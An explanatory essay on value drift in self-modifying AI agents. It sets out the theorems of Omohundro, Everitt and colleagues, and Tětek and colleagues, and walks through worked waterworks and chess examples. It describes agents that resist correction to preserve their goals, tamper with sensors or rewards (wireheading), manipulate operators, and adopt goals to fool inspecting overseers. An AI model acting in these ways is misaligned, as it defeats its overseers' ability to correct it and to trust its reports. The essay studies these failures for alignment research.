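# Value drift from optimisation error in self-modifying agents, and the case for worst-case guarantees

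## Self-modifying agents, optimisation error and value drift

A self-modifying agent can change the rule by which it, or a later version of it, will act. It might edit its own code or train the system that replaces it. Value drift occurs when the goals that such an agent or its successors pursue move away over time from those the agent began with. Both ideas belong to the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

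An agent that always chose perfectly would have a reason to keep its goals, because a successor with different goals would be worse at achieving its current ones. Agents that choose almost perfectly are less safe, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) proved in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that in the worst case their losses from self-modification grow exponentially with time. To interpret or question this result, we need precise definitions of the agent and its losses.

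### The agent and what it can earn

In the model that Tětek and colleagues use, the agent takes one action from a finite list at each time step, then receives one perception from its environment. The *history* is the record of all actions and perceptions so far. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps every possible history to a next action. Two agents with the same policy behave identically in every situation, even if their internal workings differ.

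A policy describes what the agent does. What it is after, and what it expects, takes three more ingredients. The *utility function* gives each time step a score between 0 and 1, and that score may depend on the whole history as well as on the latest event. The agent's *beliefs* assign a probability to each possible next perception, given the history and the action just taken. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of utility shrinks with each step into the future: a point of utility one step ahead counts γ, two steps ahead γ², and so on. Put together, these give the expected discounted value of following a policy π from time t onwards:

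$$V^{\pi}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \gamma^2 u_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here u is the score at each step, and the expectation is an average over the futures the agent considers possible, weighted by their probability.

When γ = 0.99, an agent that scores 1 at every step forever earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the most any agent can earn. One that scores 0.9 at every step earns 90. Distant steps count for little, since a point of utility a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the total and one five hundred steps ahead adds less than 0.01. Losses are meaningful only relative to the maximum, which depends on γ. When γ = 0.9, the maximum is only 10, so a loss of 5 is half of it, but when γ = 0.99 the same loss is a twentieth.

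The sum starts at whichever step the value is measured from. An agent with a perfect future ahead of it at step 1,000 has a value of 100 at that step, but the same future is worth less than 0.01 when measured from step 1. Tětek and colleagues measure losses from the later standpoint, that of people who are present at step 1,000 and still hold the original goals. An agent that discounts the future has little reason at step 1 to protect those people.

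An agent is an *ε-optimiser* if its expected discounted utility from a given history is at most ε below the best attainable. If γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a perfect score of 100 is attainable, the agent's expected score is at least 99. The definition limits the total loss but not its timing, so the agent might lose a hundredth of a point at every step or a whole point at once.

An agent can fall short in two ways. *Optimisation error* is the shortfall from choosing a suboptimal action, given the agent's own goals and beliefs. A chess player who knows the rules and wants to win but overlooks the best move has made an optimisation error. In *knowledge error*, the agent's utility function, beliefs or discount factor are wrong, but the agent chooses optimally given these. An example is a player who calculates flawlessly but is mistaken about how the knight moves. Tětek and colleagues call an agent with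 a slightly wrong utility function misaligned, one with slightly wrong beliefs ignorant, and one that discounts the future too steeply impatient.

### Forms of self-modification

In the formal model of self-modification, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. The agent can keep its current policy by naming it again, or it can name a different one, called the *successor*, which takes over at the next step. The model uses names because a policy must be able to pick any successor on offer, and if every conceivable policy were on offer, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. The agent therefore chooses from a smaller set of policies that have names.

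In practice, a program can modify itself directly by rewriting its own code or the stored instructions it will read later. Among indirect forms, Tětek and colleagues list manipulating the human controller, influencing the development of a future AI, and exploiting the system's own bugs or the physical limits of its hardware. For example, an assistant that persuades its operators to retrain it on a different set of conversations has changed the policy it will later act on without editing its own code. The definition doesn't require intent, so it also covers an assistant whose careless work ends up in the next version's training data and changes how that version behaves.

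Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification to itself at any time. They suspect, without proof, that an agent with only weak, indirect means of modifying itself could get almost as far, given enough time and knowledge. They also admit that their split between acting in the world and choosing a successor is artificial, because a real AI system is part of the world it acts on. Its code is stored on machines it can affect, and no formal line separates a change to itself from a change to its surroundings. Value drift also doesn't always require self-modification. In a comment on the forum post *Value drift threat models*, a reader points out that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough, because the agent must then apply values that were clear in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones.

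### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Among the indirect forms, training a successor has the best public evidence. Companies often use new models for internal AI research before releasing them publicly, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By August, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from nothing in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Anthropic uses "leading" to mean completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

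OpenAI's results are just as uneven. Its agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but they fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involve running finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

How much this speeds up progress is harder to establish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the question at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found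 most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

None of this is yet *recursive self-improvement* in Anthropic's sense, which requires an AI system to design and build its successor alone. Some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into model development, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). People at the companies therefore still make the choice of successor that the formal model gives to the agent at every step, but AI systems supply a growing share of the code, experiments and checks behind that choice.

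Some of that work is directly relevant to how people will supervise later models. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

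Scribner reports in *What "RSI" means* (2026) that researchers have found that some unwanted traits also pass from one model to another through training data. A successor's behaviour can therefore change in ways that neither its makers nor its predecessor chose, which matters more for value drift than the speed of progress does.

### Utility loss, misalignment and value drift

Utility loss, misalignment and value drift are different things. *Utility loss* is the gap between the future utility an agent could attain and what it does attain, measured by its original utility function. *Misalignment* is a mismatch, at a given moment, between what the agent pursues and what its makers intend. *Value drift* is a change over time in what the agent pursues. An agent can be misaligned from the start and never drift, and an agent that starts with a bad goal might drift into a good one.

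As a hypothetical example, an agent runs a town's waterworks. Its utility function assigns 1 to each hour the water is clean and 0 to every other hour. γ is again 0.99, so its total discounted utility can be at most 100. At some point, the agent hands control to a successor.

Suppose the successor understands the plant as well as its predecessor did and still ranks clean water above dirty water, but has stopped trying. It leaves the valves alone most of the time, and the water is clean for about one hour in five. Its value is around 20 and the utility loss around 80. Most people would call this neglect. Whether it is also drift depends on whether the successor still has the goal. It does if it would still pick clean water whenever both options took equal effort, but if it would not act on the goal under any circumstances, it is hard to say in what sense it still has one.

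In the model Tětek and colleagues use for the exponential result, a successor is only a policy. Its performance is measured by the original utility function, which stays fixed, and the model does not separately represent what the successor wants. They explicitly use utility loss as a "proxy" for the degree of misalignment. A theorem about utility loss therefore applies to both idle and treacherous successors, and does not by itself show that an agent's goals have changed.

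Now suppose the successor is as diligent as ever but wants the sensors to *report* clean water, whether or not the water is clean. As long as the sensors are accurate and hard to reach, the best way to get good readings is to clean the water, and the town notices nothing. If the successor later finds that adjusting the sensors is easier than cleaning the water, the loss may approach 100. If it never gets that chance, the utility loss stays at zero forever, even though the goal has changed completely. Large drift can therefore cause little or no utility loss, and a good record at the waterworks is poor evidence that no drift has occurred.

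*Value drift threat models* describes how an AI system's goals might be lost over several generations of successors. It imagines a system with a thousand "shards of desire", separate motives left by its training, one of which is care for humans. The system builds a successor with a somewhat different set of motives, which then builds another. Motives such as power-seeking and tool-building survive each handover because they are useful in almost any environment. Care for humans lacks this advantage, and each successor may also understand it differently. The argument is conjecture, untested by experiment, and the post's author would not be surprised if these failures never happened. Its main contribution is the suggestion that goals differ in whether anything outside the agent helps to preserve them.

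The most awkward case is a successor that revises its values after reflection its makers would endorse. Suppose it comes to believe that the fish in the river matter too, and during a drought it leaves them enough water to live, which reduces the town's supply. Its makers hear the reasons and agree. The successor may still score 10 points out of 100 lower on the original utility function. This is drift by definition, since its goals have moved away from the original ones. Whether it is misalignment depends on whether the makers' intentions are what they wrote down at the start or what they would want after thinking it over. If the original function was only a first draft, measuring drift by utility loss counts an improvement as a loss.

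We cannot settle this case by asking the successor. An AI that notices its values shifting might stop the shift, as *Value drift threat models* observes, or it might call the shift "correct moral reasoning", as people describe the change that led their societies to abhor slavery. It might also notice the shift but be unable to stop it, like an addict. The makers' approval is better evidence but not conclusive, because influencing one's operators is itself a form of self-modification, and a successor can win their approval whether or not it gives them good reasons.

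### What behaviour can reveal

Suppose an observer knows only that the successor left a valve shut and the water turned foul. The successor may not have searched for the best action, may want something other than clean water, or may have believed that the valve was broken. Or it may discount the future too steeply, so that an immediate drawback of opening the valve outweighed a benefit next week. Each explanation fits the facts but places the error in a different part of the agent.

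Watching an agent for longer helps less than one would expect, because every policy, however foolish, is perfect for some utility function. Under the definitions above, utility may depend on everything that has happened so far, so a utility function can score 1 for every history in which all the actions match the policy and 0 for every other history. Similarly, a successor that follows the worst possible policy for a utility function u behaves exactly like one that follows the best possible policy for 1 − u. Even a complete list of what an agent would do in every conceivable situation therefore doesn't show whether it is pursuing one goal competently or failing completely at the opposite goal.

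In practice people break such ties with assumptions, such as that the agent is fairly competent and its goal fairly simple. They can also look beyond behaviour to how the system was trained or what happens inside it. A third option is to intervene. If the engineers tell the successor that the valve works and it then opens the valve, a false belief was probably to blame. But this inference assumes that the successor trusts the engineers and behaves the same way under test, which is doubtful if its goal is to look good on the sensors.

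The discussion below the post *Value drift threat models* raises a further ambiguity. An agent that pursues a measurable stand-in for the real target will seem to care less about the target as it gets more capable. This looks like drift from outside, but the agent is only getting better at pursuing the same goal.

An advantage of utility loss is that it can be defined without diagnosing why the agent failed. A town with foul water has lost the same amount whether the people running its waterworks are idle, deceitful or misinformed. The diagnosis still matters for repairing the agent or predicting what it will do next.

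### Kinds of guarantee

A *worst-case* statement bounds the loss in every case the assumptions allow, however unlikely. An *average-case* statement bounds the expected loss under a given probability distribution over cases. A *high-probability* statement bounds the loss in all cases except a set whose total probability is small and known.

These definitions can give very different results for the same case. Suppose one successor in a thousand loses all 100 points and the other 999 lose nothing. The worst-case loss is 100, the average loss is 0.1, and there is a 99.9% probability of no loss. The worst-case figure requires only knowing that the bad successor is possible, while the other two depend on its one-in-a-thousand probability, which someone has to supply and defend.

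A single theorem can also combine worst-case and average-case analysis. The main bound of Tětek and colleagues holds for every agent whose optimisation error stays within the limit, so it is a worst-case statement about agents, but the loss it bounds is an average over the agent's possible perceptions. They chose worst-case analysis because it shows whether formal guarantees of an agent's behaviour are possible, and they acknowledge that it may be too pessimistic.

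Can small errors of choice grow without limit as an agent repeatedly modifies itself, until it loses all the value it could have attained? Should its builders demand a guarantee that this cannot happen?

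## Why a perfect optimiser would keep its goals

The argument that a capable agent would protect its goals is older than the theorems about it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he presented at a conference in March 2008, held that almost all self-improving systems will guard their utility functions against modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that appears unless something explicitly counteracts it. His reasoning runs as follows:

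1. An agent chooses between actions by predicting where they lead and scoring the results with the utility function it has now.
2. Changing that utility function is itself an action, and an unusually far-reaching one, because every later choice will follow the new function.
3. A successor with a different utility function will aim at different outcomes. These will usually score lower on the present function than what the agent would have achieved unchanged.
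4. The agent therefore rates the change below leaving its utility function alone, and doesn't make it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "now" in the first premise. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that values only winning at chess, and someone who tries to make it play checkers too. Suppose the robot wins ten games of chess a day and would win five of each game after the change. The altered robot would value all ten wins and have no regrets, but the present robot makes the decision. It gives checkers no weight, so it predicts that its daily score will fall from ten to five, and it resists.

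The same calculation favours other kinds of self-modification. Omohundro pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a faster algorithm improves performance for the rest of the system's life, while a rewrite that subtly shifts the goal does damage for just as long. He therefore expected such systems to study their own workings carefully before changing them. His example of the danger was an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. Bostrom adds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the argument covers only final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. The chess robot will drop the subgoal of mastering an opening once it learns that the opening loses.

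The argument also assumes that the agent has a utility function to protect, which Omohundro tried to derive as well. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each leg and never ending up better off by their own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent without such weaknesses behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, so a system that repairs its own irrationalities should end up with one. This part of the case is weaker, because a system whose goals conflict has no single current utility function to use in choosing among the candidates, and the four steps apply only once it has settled on one. Bostrom suspects that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

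Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent while the function stored inside it has the value zero. Storing a large function might use resources worth more to the agent than the function's rarely used parts. An agent might also gain by adding a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, and letting its enemies see it, since this could deter them from attacking. Bostrom's similar list includes agents that adopt the goal of keeping their word so that others will trade with them. In all these cases the agent still judges by its present goals, but the third premise fails because the utility function matters in some way other than through the choices it leads to.

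### Choosing an action and a successor together

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument and looked for cases where it fails. They set out the model that Tětek and colleagues later adopted, in which each action also specifies the next policy. Orseau and Ring had published a similar model in 2011, in which the agent could rewrite its own program and the environment could read that program but not alter it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau call such an agent "mortal" because it can turn itself into something that no longer optimises its utility function.

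Everitt and colleagues also define a version in which the agent's action sets its next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for it. This version is no more restrictive, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, so the agent can still reach any behaviour. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in either version. A program that plays better after a thousand games may have followed the same policy throughout, because a policy maps the whole history, including those games, to an action. By contrast, a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, whether or not the damage was intended.

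The main example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It gets back the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and its initial utility function equals that reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the top score. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

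Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating it. Let $u_k$ be the utility function in force at step k, and $h_k$ the record of moves and perceptions up to the end of that step, leaving out any self-modifications. At step t, the value of an action is then one of these:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

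$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{successors}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

The subscript on each expectation shows which policy chooses the future actions in the agent's forecast. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, but forecasts as if its current policy would choose every future action, even after it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but forecasts the actions each successor would actually take.

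Some invented numbers show the difference. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose the agent at its best averages a reward of 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 60. A successor whose reward function is "return 1" has no reason to play well, so suppose it averages 0.1 per step on the original function, for a total of 10. Suppose also that the agent can switch to this successor and make a good chess move in the same step.

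| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching to "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 0.6 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.5 | Keeps it |

In Theorem 14, Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent's choice generalises beyond the example. After any history, a policy that keeps setting the utility function to 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because every future step then scores 1 and the discounted sum reaches its maximum, 1/(1 − γ). The chess moves don't affect this sum, so the agent may play anything. The same result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successors' moves, because it still lets those successors do the scoring. In the worst scenario that Everitt and colleagues describe, the altered agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and people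 may find it hard to stop. In a milder one, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor they name at some step, because it forecasts that its present policy will make all the future moves and the named successor will never act. (For simplicity, the theorem considers only policies that ignore the record of past modifications.) Such an agent doesn't seek to damage itself, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. An ignorant rover would take the route over the rock if that route were slightly shorter. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the typical result of designing an agent as though its actions could affect only the world outside it. Giving the agent an accurate model of its own hardware is not enough to prevent this, since it could still rank its options by the ignorant formula.

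### Why no successor does worse

Theorem 16 is the formal counterpart of Omohundro's argument. Suppose a realistic agent starts with a policy, π₁, that is optimal for its original utility function. Then at every later step, whatever the agent has perceived, the policy in charge takes an action worth exactly as much as the one π₁ would have taken:

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

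Here h is the history so far, π_t is the policy in use at step t, and the subscript 1 means that the scores come from the original utility function.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The first action is optimal by assumption. Now suppose that the policy in charge at any later step acts optimally by the original function. Its action includes naming the next policy. If it named one that would respond suboptimally to some possible perception, the action would have a lower expected value, because the agent's beliefs give every perception a probability above zero. The agent could have made the same move in the world and named π₁, which responds optimally to every perception. Naming the flawed successor would therefore contradict the assumption that the current policy acts optimally. So the next policy also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

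The argument requires π₁ to be on the list of policies that the agent can name. Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal policy always exists, even when the list is infinitely long, and that it can always be given a name. The argument also assumes perfect optimisation at every step. If the bad response follows a one-in-a-million perception, the expected loss is tiny, but a perfect optimiser would still not accept it. An agent that tolerates small shortfalls might accept it, and its successors could then go much further wrong.

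The theorem guarantees performance on the original goal, but it does not guarantee that the agent keeps that goal, because different actions can have equal value. A realistic agent may rewrite itself to run faster, or switch between two equally good moves. It may halve every score in its utility function, since this changes none of its choices. It could even hand the waterworks to the successor whose only goal is good sensor readings, if that successor would never get a chance to tamper with the readings.

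Theorem 16 holds only *on-policy*, that is, for histories that the agent's own actions can produce. If the chess agent always opens with its king's pawn, the theorem does not rule out a successor with an instruction to resign every game in which it has opened with the queen's pawn. A perfect optimiser has no reason to remove this instruction because it would never take effect, but an agent that sometimes typed the wrong move would have a reason to.

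Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent using a formula equivalent to the realistic one always names itself as its successor. He assumed that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Hibbard found this reasonable because an agent has little reason to change for no gain. But under this assumption the agent settles every tie by staying the same, so he proved only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers *all* optimal policies, however they break ties. Everitt and colleagues consider this more relevant to safety, where people want to know "that things cannot go wrong rather than things can go right".

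They also observe that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. An agent that has no idea what a change would do sees no difference between successors, so a rule against changing without a gain keeps it as it is. Without the rule, it might choose any successor. Hibbard's result therefore does not distinguish an agent that understands the danger of self-modification from one that stays the same only because of the rule.

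None of these results stop an agent from changing its mind about facts. Hibbard points out that an agent can't tell whether a new model of the world is better by forecasting, because it would have to make the forecast with the model it already has. It improves its predictions by learning from past observations, which the formal framework already includes. Forecasting is the right way to evaluate a change of goals, and the agent judges the forecast outcomes with its present utility function.

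### Conditions and drawbacks

The guarantee for realistic agents depends on the following conditions:

- The agent foresees what its self-modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues simply give it this knowledge, and they name the case in which it has to learn about such effects as an important next step.
- It scores the future with its current utility function, even for the period when a successor will have a different one.
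- It optimises perfectly. A restatement of Hibbard's result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this explicit by assuming that the agent has adequate resources to calculate the best choice.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs depend on self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues call this *modification-independence*.

A utility function is modification-independent if it gives the same score to any two histories with the same moves and perceptions, whatever the agent did to itself along the way. Designers therefore can't build a penalty for self-modification into such a function. Everitt and colleagues see it as an advantage that their result doesn't need one, since a penalty that exempted useful changes, such as switching to a faster version of the same program, might be hard to write.

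The condition on beliefs is more restrictive. The agent's next perception may depend on its actions, but not on which policy or utility function it has just adopted, so nobody outside can inspect the agent and react to what they find. This excludes agents that deter enemies by displaying a taste for revenge, or win trading partners by adopting the goal of keeping their word. It also excludes overseers who inspect an AI system's goals and shut it down if they dislike them. Omohundro's 2013 article mentions criminal systems that might accept law-abiding goals to avoid prison. A perfectly realistic agent facing such overseers might have good reason to change its goals, and Theorem 16 does not apply to it.

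Even when all the conditions hold, an agent can keep its utility function and still defeat its makers' purpose. The chess agent's original function is the reward it receives. If the agent is realistic, it will refuse "return 1", but it may still tamper with the chess program so that it receives a reward of 1 whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues call this *wireheading* and treat it separately, because the agent corrupts the evidence without changing its goal. Ring and Orseau had modelled it with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own perceptions. They argued that a reward-seeking agent will use the box once it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For a chess agent that expects 0.6, the threshold is about 71%.

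Omohundro's remedy was to define utility by what happens in the world, so that a chess robot would value winning games rather than increasing the number in its win counter. Hibbard applied this idea to two simple agents. They compute utility from a learned model of their environment, so blinding themselves makes that model less accurate and lowers the utility they can expect. He then used his result on self-modification to argue that such an agent would not later adopt a utility function that made self-deception attractive. He acknowledged that these examples are not a general proof.

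Everitt and colleagues themselves raise the most serious drawback, which is that a realistic agent will resist correction if its original utility function is wrong. If the engineers at the waterworks wanted to add some weight for the fish in the river, the agent would have the same reason to prevent that change as to prevent sabotage. Alignment researchers call the willingness to accept such corrections *corrigibility*. An ignorant agent has no motive to resist them, but it also has no motive to avoid wrecking itself.

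Designers might instead let the agent learn what its makers value, but how it learns is important. If learning means replacing the utility function as evidence comes in, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because its current function gives it no credit for satisfying a later one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes an alternative, in which the agent's fixed utility function is an average over many candidate functions, each weighted by its probability given the history so far:

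$$\sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

New evidence about the fish then changes the weights without changing the rule that combines them, and the agent has no reason to stop learning in order to protect its current function. Exploration raises a similar problem. Designers often make agents try actions at random so that they don't get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. These random actions usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop taking them.

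## How a small optimisation error can grow exponentially

A perfect optimiser never chooses a successor that would do worse by its original goals, but an agent that tolerates small shortfalls may. Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues gives an upper bound on the resulting loss, which grows exponentially with time.

The theorem is about a self-modifying agent that is an ε-optimiser at step 1, before it has done or perceived anything. As in the perfect case, its utility function and beliefs must not depend on self-modifications. Then for every step t from 1 onwards,

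$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h, \pi_t(h))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(h, \pi_1(h))\big] - \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

- h is the history before step t, including the record of the successors named so far.
- π₁ is the agent's first policy, and π_t is the policy in charge at step t.
- Q(h, π(h)) is the expected discounted utility, by the original utility function, of the action that π takes after h and of everything that follows. Since the action names a successor, this includes what later successors do.
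- 𝔼 is an average over the histories that could have arisen by step t. The policies in charge determine the actions, and the agent's beliefs supply the probabilities of the perceptions.
- ε is the shortfall that the agent tolerates at step 1, and γ is its discount factor.

The left side is what the agent can expect to earn from step t onwards if π_t continues. The first term on the right is what it could expect to earn if π₁ replaced π_t at that step. The loss is the difference between the two, and it can't exceed the smaller of $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Because γ is below 1, the first bound grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. The second is the most that any agent can earn, so once the first bound exceeds it, the theorem no longer rules out a total loss.

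Both values are measured from step t. Measured from step 1, the agent's total loss never exceeds ε. Tětek and colleagues accept that people who care only about utility discounted to the start needn't worry about the deterioration. But they expect builders will usually discount for a practical reason, for example because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Those builders would still want the system to work at step 1,000.

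### Why later losses can be larger

The proof is short. Let δ be the expected loss at step t, and let V be the value, measured from step 1, of what the agent and its successors actually do. V consists of the discounted points from the steps before t, plus the value at step t shrunk by the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$:

$$V = (\text{points before step } t) + \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(h, \pi_t(h))\big]$$

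Now imagine an agent that does exactly the same until step t and then acts as π₁ would. Its value, V′, differs only in the last term, so V′ − V = $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. It can't exceed V*, the best value attainable from step 1. And since the original agent is an ε-optimiser at step 1, V is at most ε below V*. Therefore

$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta = V' - V \le V^* - V \le \varepsilon$$

Dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the growing limit. The fixed limit holds because no agent can lose more than the maximum.

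When the discount factor γ is 0.99, a point at step 300 is worth about one-twentieth of a point at step 1. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of one point at step 1 can therefore lose about 20 points at step 300 without exceeding the same tolerance, as measured from step 1.

The proof uses modification-independence when it compares the real agent with the imaginary one. To put π₁ in charge at step t, an agent has to name it at step t − 1, which changes the record of named successors. If perceptions or scores depended on that record, the imaginary agent might face a different world from the real one. Modification-independence rules this out. Even if π₁ would react to the changed record, some other policy makes the moves that π₁ would have made, and V* is at least that policy's value.

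The same arithmetic causes problems in public policy. According to *The Further Future*, an essay on social discount rates, a rate of 5% makes one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding once a year gives about 285 million instead, but that conclusion is still hard to accept.

### A chain of policies that reaches the bound

An upper limit on losses might be far too pessimistic. Tětek and colleagues show that this one isn't, by constructing an agent that comes within a factor of γ of it. The agent's world is about as simple as possible. There is only one perception, so there is nothing to learn, and there are two actions, a good one that scores 1 and a bad one that scores 0. The policies form a chain, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and each names the next as its successor. Every policy up to a cut-off b takes the good action, and every policy after it takes the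 bad one. The cut-off is

$$b = 1 + \frac{\ln\big((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon\big)}{\ln \gamma}$$

This formula gives the earliest step at which the agent's tolerance, ε, allows the failure to begin. If the agent loses every point from step t onwards, its total loss, discounted to step 1, is $\gamma^{t-1}/(1-\gamma)$. The cut-off is where this loss has fallen to ε.

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the maximum of 100, b is about 459.2, so the agent switches from good actions to bad ones after step 459. At the waterworks, where each step is an hour, the town's water is clean for a little over nineteen days and then becomes foul permanently. At hour 1 the agent values this plan at 99.01 out of 100, which is within its tolerance.

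| Step | Worth of one point, seen from step 1 | Permitted loss | Loss of the chain | Score of the chain at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 1 |
| 460 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

As the last column shows, the chain does nothing wrong for 459 steps, so the exponential curve doesn't describe a gradual decline in performance. The loss at step 300 is already 20 points, but all of it lies in the future, and it grows because the failure is getting nearer. An observer who judged the chain by its scores would find no fault until it became worthless. Testing each new version doesn't necessarily help either, since Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, constructed a series of updates in which a score from limited testing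 rises every time while true performance falls.

Performance can also decline gradually within the same tolerance. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 falls short by 0.005 of a point at step 1, and the shortfall grows by half a per cent per step until nothing is left to lose, shortly after step 1,060. Measured from step 1, the total discounted loss is less than one point. By contrast, an agent that loses a hundredth of a point at every step never deteriorates, because its discounted loss is one point measured from any step. Tětek and colleagues point out that their result doesn't imply that every such agent will do as badly as the bound allows.

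The chain changes its policy at every step, but a single change could cause exactly the same loss. A policy could name itself as its successor for 458 steps and then, at step 459, name one that always takes the bad action. The bound depends on how much time has passed, not on how many times the agent has modified itself. In this example, then, the loss comes from a single failure that was too far in the future to matter at step 1, rather than from many small errors that build on each other.

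The theorem measures loss relative to π₁ put back in charge, while the table measures the chain's losses relative to the best attainable value. If someone put π₁ back in charge at step 460, it would take another 459 good steps and then fail again, so it would be worth about 99 points, not 100. At step 1, the theorem compares π₁ with itself, so the loss is zero. The two measures never differ by more than ε, and a small change to the chain removes the difference from step 2 onwards. In the changed chain, if π₁ is in charge after step 1, it hands over to a policy that always takes the good action.

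Theorem 7 also bounds the harm from restoring the original policy. If π_t happens to be better than π₁, restoring π₁ lowers the expected value by at most ε, provided that π₁ is still an ε-optimiser at that point. Otherwise, restoring π₁ may recover almost all of the lost value. In the original chain, an operator who restored π₁ every 400 steps would never see a bad action.

### How the time to total loss depends on ε and γ

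With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss doubles about every 69 steps, whatever ε is. A smaller ε only lowers the starting point, and making it ten times smaller adds 229 steps before the permitted loss becomes total. That happens at step 460 if ε is 1, step 918 if ε is 0.01, and by step 1,834 if ε is one millionth.

The table below compares three discount factors, with ε at 1% and at 0.01% of the maximum.

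| γ | Maximum | Permitted loss doubles every | Total from step (ε = 1% of maximum) | Total from step (ε = 0.01% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 steps | 45 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 steps | 460 | 918 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 steps | 4,604 | 9,207 |

An agent that discounts more steeply can deteriorate sooner. At γ = 0.9 and an error of 1%, the town could have foul water before the end of the second day.

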